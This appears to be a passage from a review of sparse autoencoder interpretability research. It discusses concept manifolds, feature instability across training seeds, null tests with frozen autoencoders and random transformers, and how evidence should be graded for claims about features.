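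Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs handle such shapes at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE and checked how many features each needed to rebuild the activations for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. A fixed group of about three features could in principle cover a curve that lies in a three-dimensional space, but the SAEs used many more, with ranges that overlapped and were partly redundant. In most SAEs, some of the features for years responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

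If each feature covers a small stretch of a curve, that could explain several known weaknesses of SAEs. A feature's label would make sense only alongside its neighbours' labels, and strengthening one feature alone would push the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of features rather than single features. They fitted a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This grouped the features for colours, days and temperatures better than comparing decoder directions did, and it also found an unexpected group concerned with uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call the approach a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

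A circular arrangement doesn't prove that the model uses the whole circle, however. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's activation around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They then looked for something that the space between the days might represent:

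- Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees towards a neighbouring day, when the days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.
- Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train. A change of the same size in a direction off the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

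Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to form a ring. If so, an SAE with one feature per day divides this concept roughly as the model does, and it would be wrong to treat the circle as the true unit. Their result covers only weekdays, however. Temperature and colour vary continuously in the world, so the model may well represent their intermediate values.

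### How many features survive a new random seed

If an SAE found the model's own units, the random weights it starts training from shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both methods paired it with the same feature, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

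Two 32K SAEs trained with different seeds on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and two 131K SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. More features or a higher L0 reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 in a detection test, although its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose infer that any single training run misses some interpretable features. They see an SAE's features as one useful way of dividing the activations rather than a list of what the model itself uses.

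In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each for layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably because the SAEs were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. The table shows how stability depended on the activation function. Stable features are those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and unstable features are those that reappeared in at most 5%.

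| Activation function | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.7% |

Training for longer helped only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable.

Removing random groups of stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features, which were active less than half as often. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations can reverse this at the very top of an importance ranking. In the automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% and 32%. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy from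 the description alone. Someone with a single released SAE can't repeat the training, but can treat a label about word fragments or punctuation as a warning that the feature may be unstable.

The unstable features change from run to run, but the space they span changes much less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of that space in one SAE also fitted the other SAEs' unstable features well. They demonstrated a possible cause with 100 artificial directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 were unrestricted and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because there are many ways to choose directions within a plane, as with the weekday circle.

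The shared space in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane, though. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the residual stream's, compared with 80% for stable features. Even a random space of that size would contain about 60% of any vector's squared length, so some of the agreement between runs is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that their mechanism explains every unstable feature.

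A feature can reappear in every run and still be wrong. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so SAEs trained from different seeds can have the same error. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so finding a feature in two of them is weaker evidence than finding it in two SAEs trained from different seeds.

### Autoencoders with random parts

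If good scores show that an SAE has found meaningful directions, an SAE prevented from learning them should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three handicapped versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
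- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, then compared them on four common measures. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Interpretability is a detection score, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature classifies texts. For the causal editing test, they transfer selected coefficients from one input to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

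| Measure | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The last two probing scores were measured at a higher L0, where the trained SAE also scored 0.70. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features still had interpretability scores above 0.7.

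The near-matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, whose directions can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting value can still reach 0.6 with another direction that training selects. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given direction. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and the trained SAEs were clearly better than these at reconstruction and editing, but hardly better at probing. Even the fully frozen versions learn something, because a frozen decoder is still paired with a trained encoder that determines when each feature is active.

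The size of the dictionary also helps the random versions, because some of its 73,728 features will separate any two groups of texts fairly well by chance. The editing test adds more flexibility by training a mask that determines which coefficients to transfer.

The comparison therefore refutes the common inference that an SAE with high scores must have found the model's own units. It doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their results on artificial data support the same criticism, because most SAEs reconstructed the data decently but recovered few of the true directions.

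It is also uncertain how far the result applies to released SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the loss falls early in training, while the decoder directions are still near their random starting values. Gemma Scope's SAEs trained for much longer, so their decoder directions may have moved further from those values. Running the four measures on a long-trained SAE and a soft-frozen one with the same training budget would show whether the result holds after longer training.

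The handicapped versions should fail on at least one measure, stability across seeds. If two soft-frozen features start from unrelated random directions and both move as far as they can towards the same target, their similarity to each other would be only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, well below the usual cutoff of 0.7. About half of the TopK features for GPT-2 passed that cutoff in nearly every run, and small adjustments to random directions couldn't explain that.

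### Autoencoders on random transformers

A second null test randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also used versions of each model that had learned nothing or almost nothing. One was the model before its first training step. Another had every weight replaced with random values of the same average size and spread, and a third was randomised the same way but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a token had no consistent representation.

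They then scored descriptions of 100 features per SAE by fuzzing. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger at the smallest sizes, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random models.

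A transformer with random weights can produce readable features because its input already has structure. The word "because" always has the same embedding, and random layers change that embedding without erasing it, so an SAE can recover a feature for "because" even though the model can't predict text. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may also make activations sparser than the input, but they leave the exact cause open.

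A high average interpretability score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned. But the features SAEs find in trained and random models do differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it stayed low, with most features responding to one or a few tokens.

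Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a trained GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised one. In the trained model, a large group of features was stable across seeds. This group nearly disappeared in the random model, although some of that model's SAEs still had high interpretability scores. At least in GPT-2, stability therefore detects a difference between trained and random models that interpretability scores miss.

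Tests that depend on context can also expose features that only track a token. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in "outer space" and "the space between his teeth". The strongest feature on the word should be the same in both sentences if the meaning is the same, and different if it isn't. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, ReLU did best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although the two newer designs usually reconstruct activations better. The test is crude because an SAE could mark the meaning with its second strongest feature. But TopK recovered more of the true directions than any other design tested on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, so the choice of test can reverse the ranking of designs.

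### Matching the evidence to the claim

How much any of this matters depends on what someone wants to say about a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of claim and grade the evidence for each:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits | Selected examples that activate the feature | Correct predictions on new texts, active and inactive | Surviving counterexamples and telling the feature apart from similar ones |
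| The feature predicts something | A correlation in the data used to find it | Accuracy on new data, compared with a suitable baseline | Accuracy on other kinds of data, with equal supervision for the baseline and checks for confounds |
| The model uses the feature | Features active together, or an edit without proper controls | A targeted edit with the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes and of the later steps in the computation |
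| The feature can control the output | A few successful examples | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Equally careful tuning of rival methods, and tests of robustness and of how long the effect lasts |

A feature's description is a claim about the SAE, so it can be accurate even if the feature is an accident of one training run. Because of absorption, the main check needed is a search for texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature. Examples of activating text can't reveal these gaps. If a feature activates on most but not all words that start with S, its label should include that limit.

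A feature that detects toxic text on new data is useful for prediction even if it isn't one of the model's own units. But results with frozen SAEs show that a large dictionary may contain a good feature for a given task partly by chance, which makes a probe baseline and fresh test data even more important.

Splitting, absorption and seed dependence are most damaging to the claim that the model uses a feature. An error-preserving edit with a matched random control shows that the direction affects the output. To support the stronger claim that the model uses the feature, a researcher should also test the features most likely to share the concept, singly and together, and check whether SAEs of other widths or seeds lead to the same explanation. If only one dictionary supports it, it is safer to make a claim about the space that a group of features spans. Repeating the edit with a soft-frozen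 SAE would also help, since an effect that appears there too doesn't depend on the SAE having learned the right directions.

Using features to control a model requires the fewest assumptions about how it works. Soft-frozen directions edited facts about cities as well as fully trained ones, so a successful edit is little evidence that the features are the model's own units, but it may be all the user needs. Evidence for using the edit should then come from the task itself, including whether a prompt or a simple steering vector works better, what else the edit changes, and whether the effect lasts through a long conversation.
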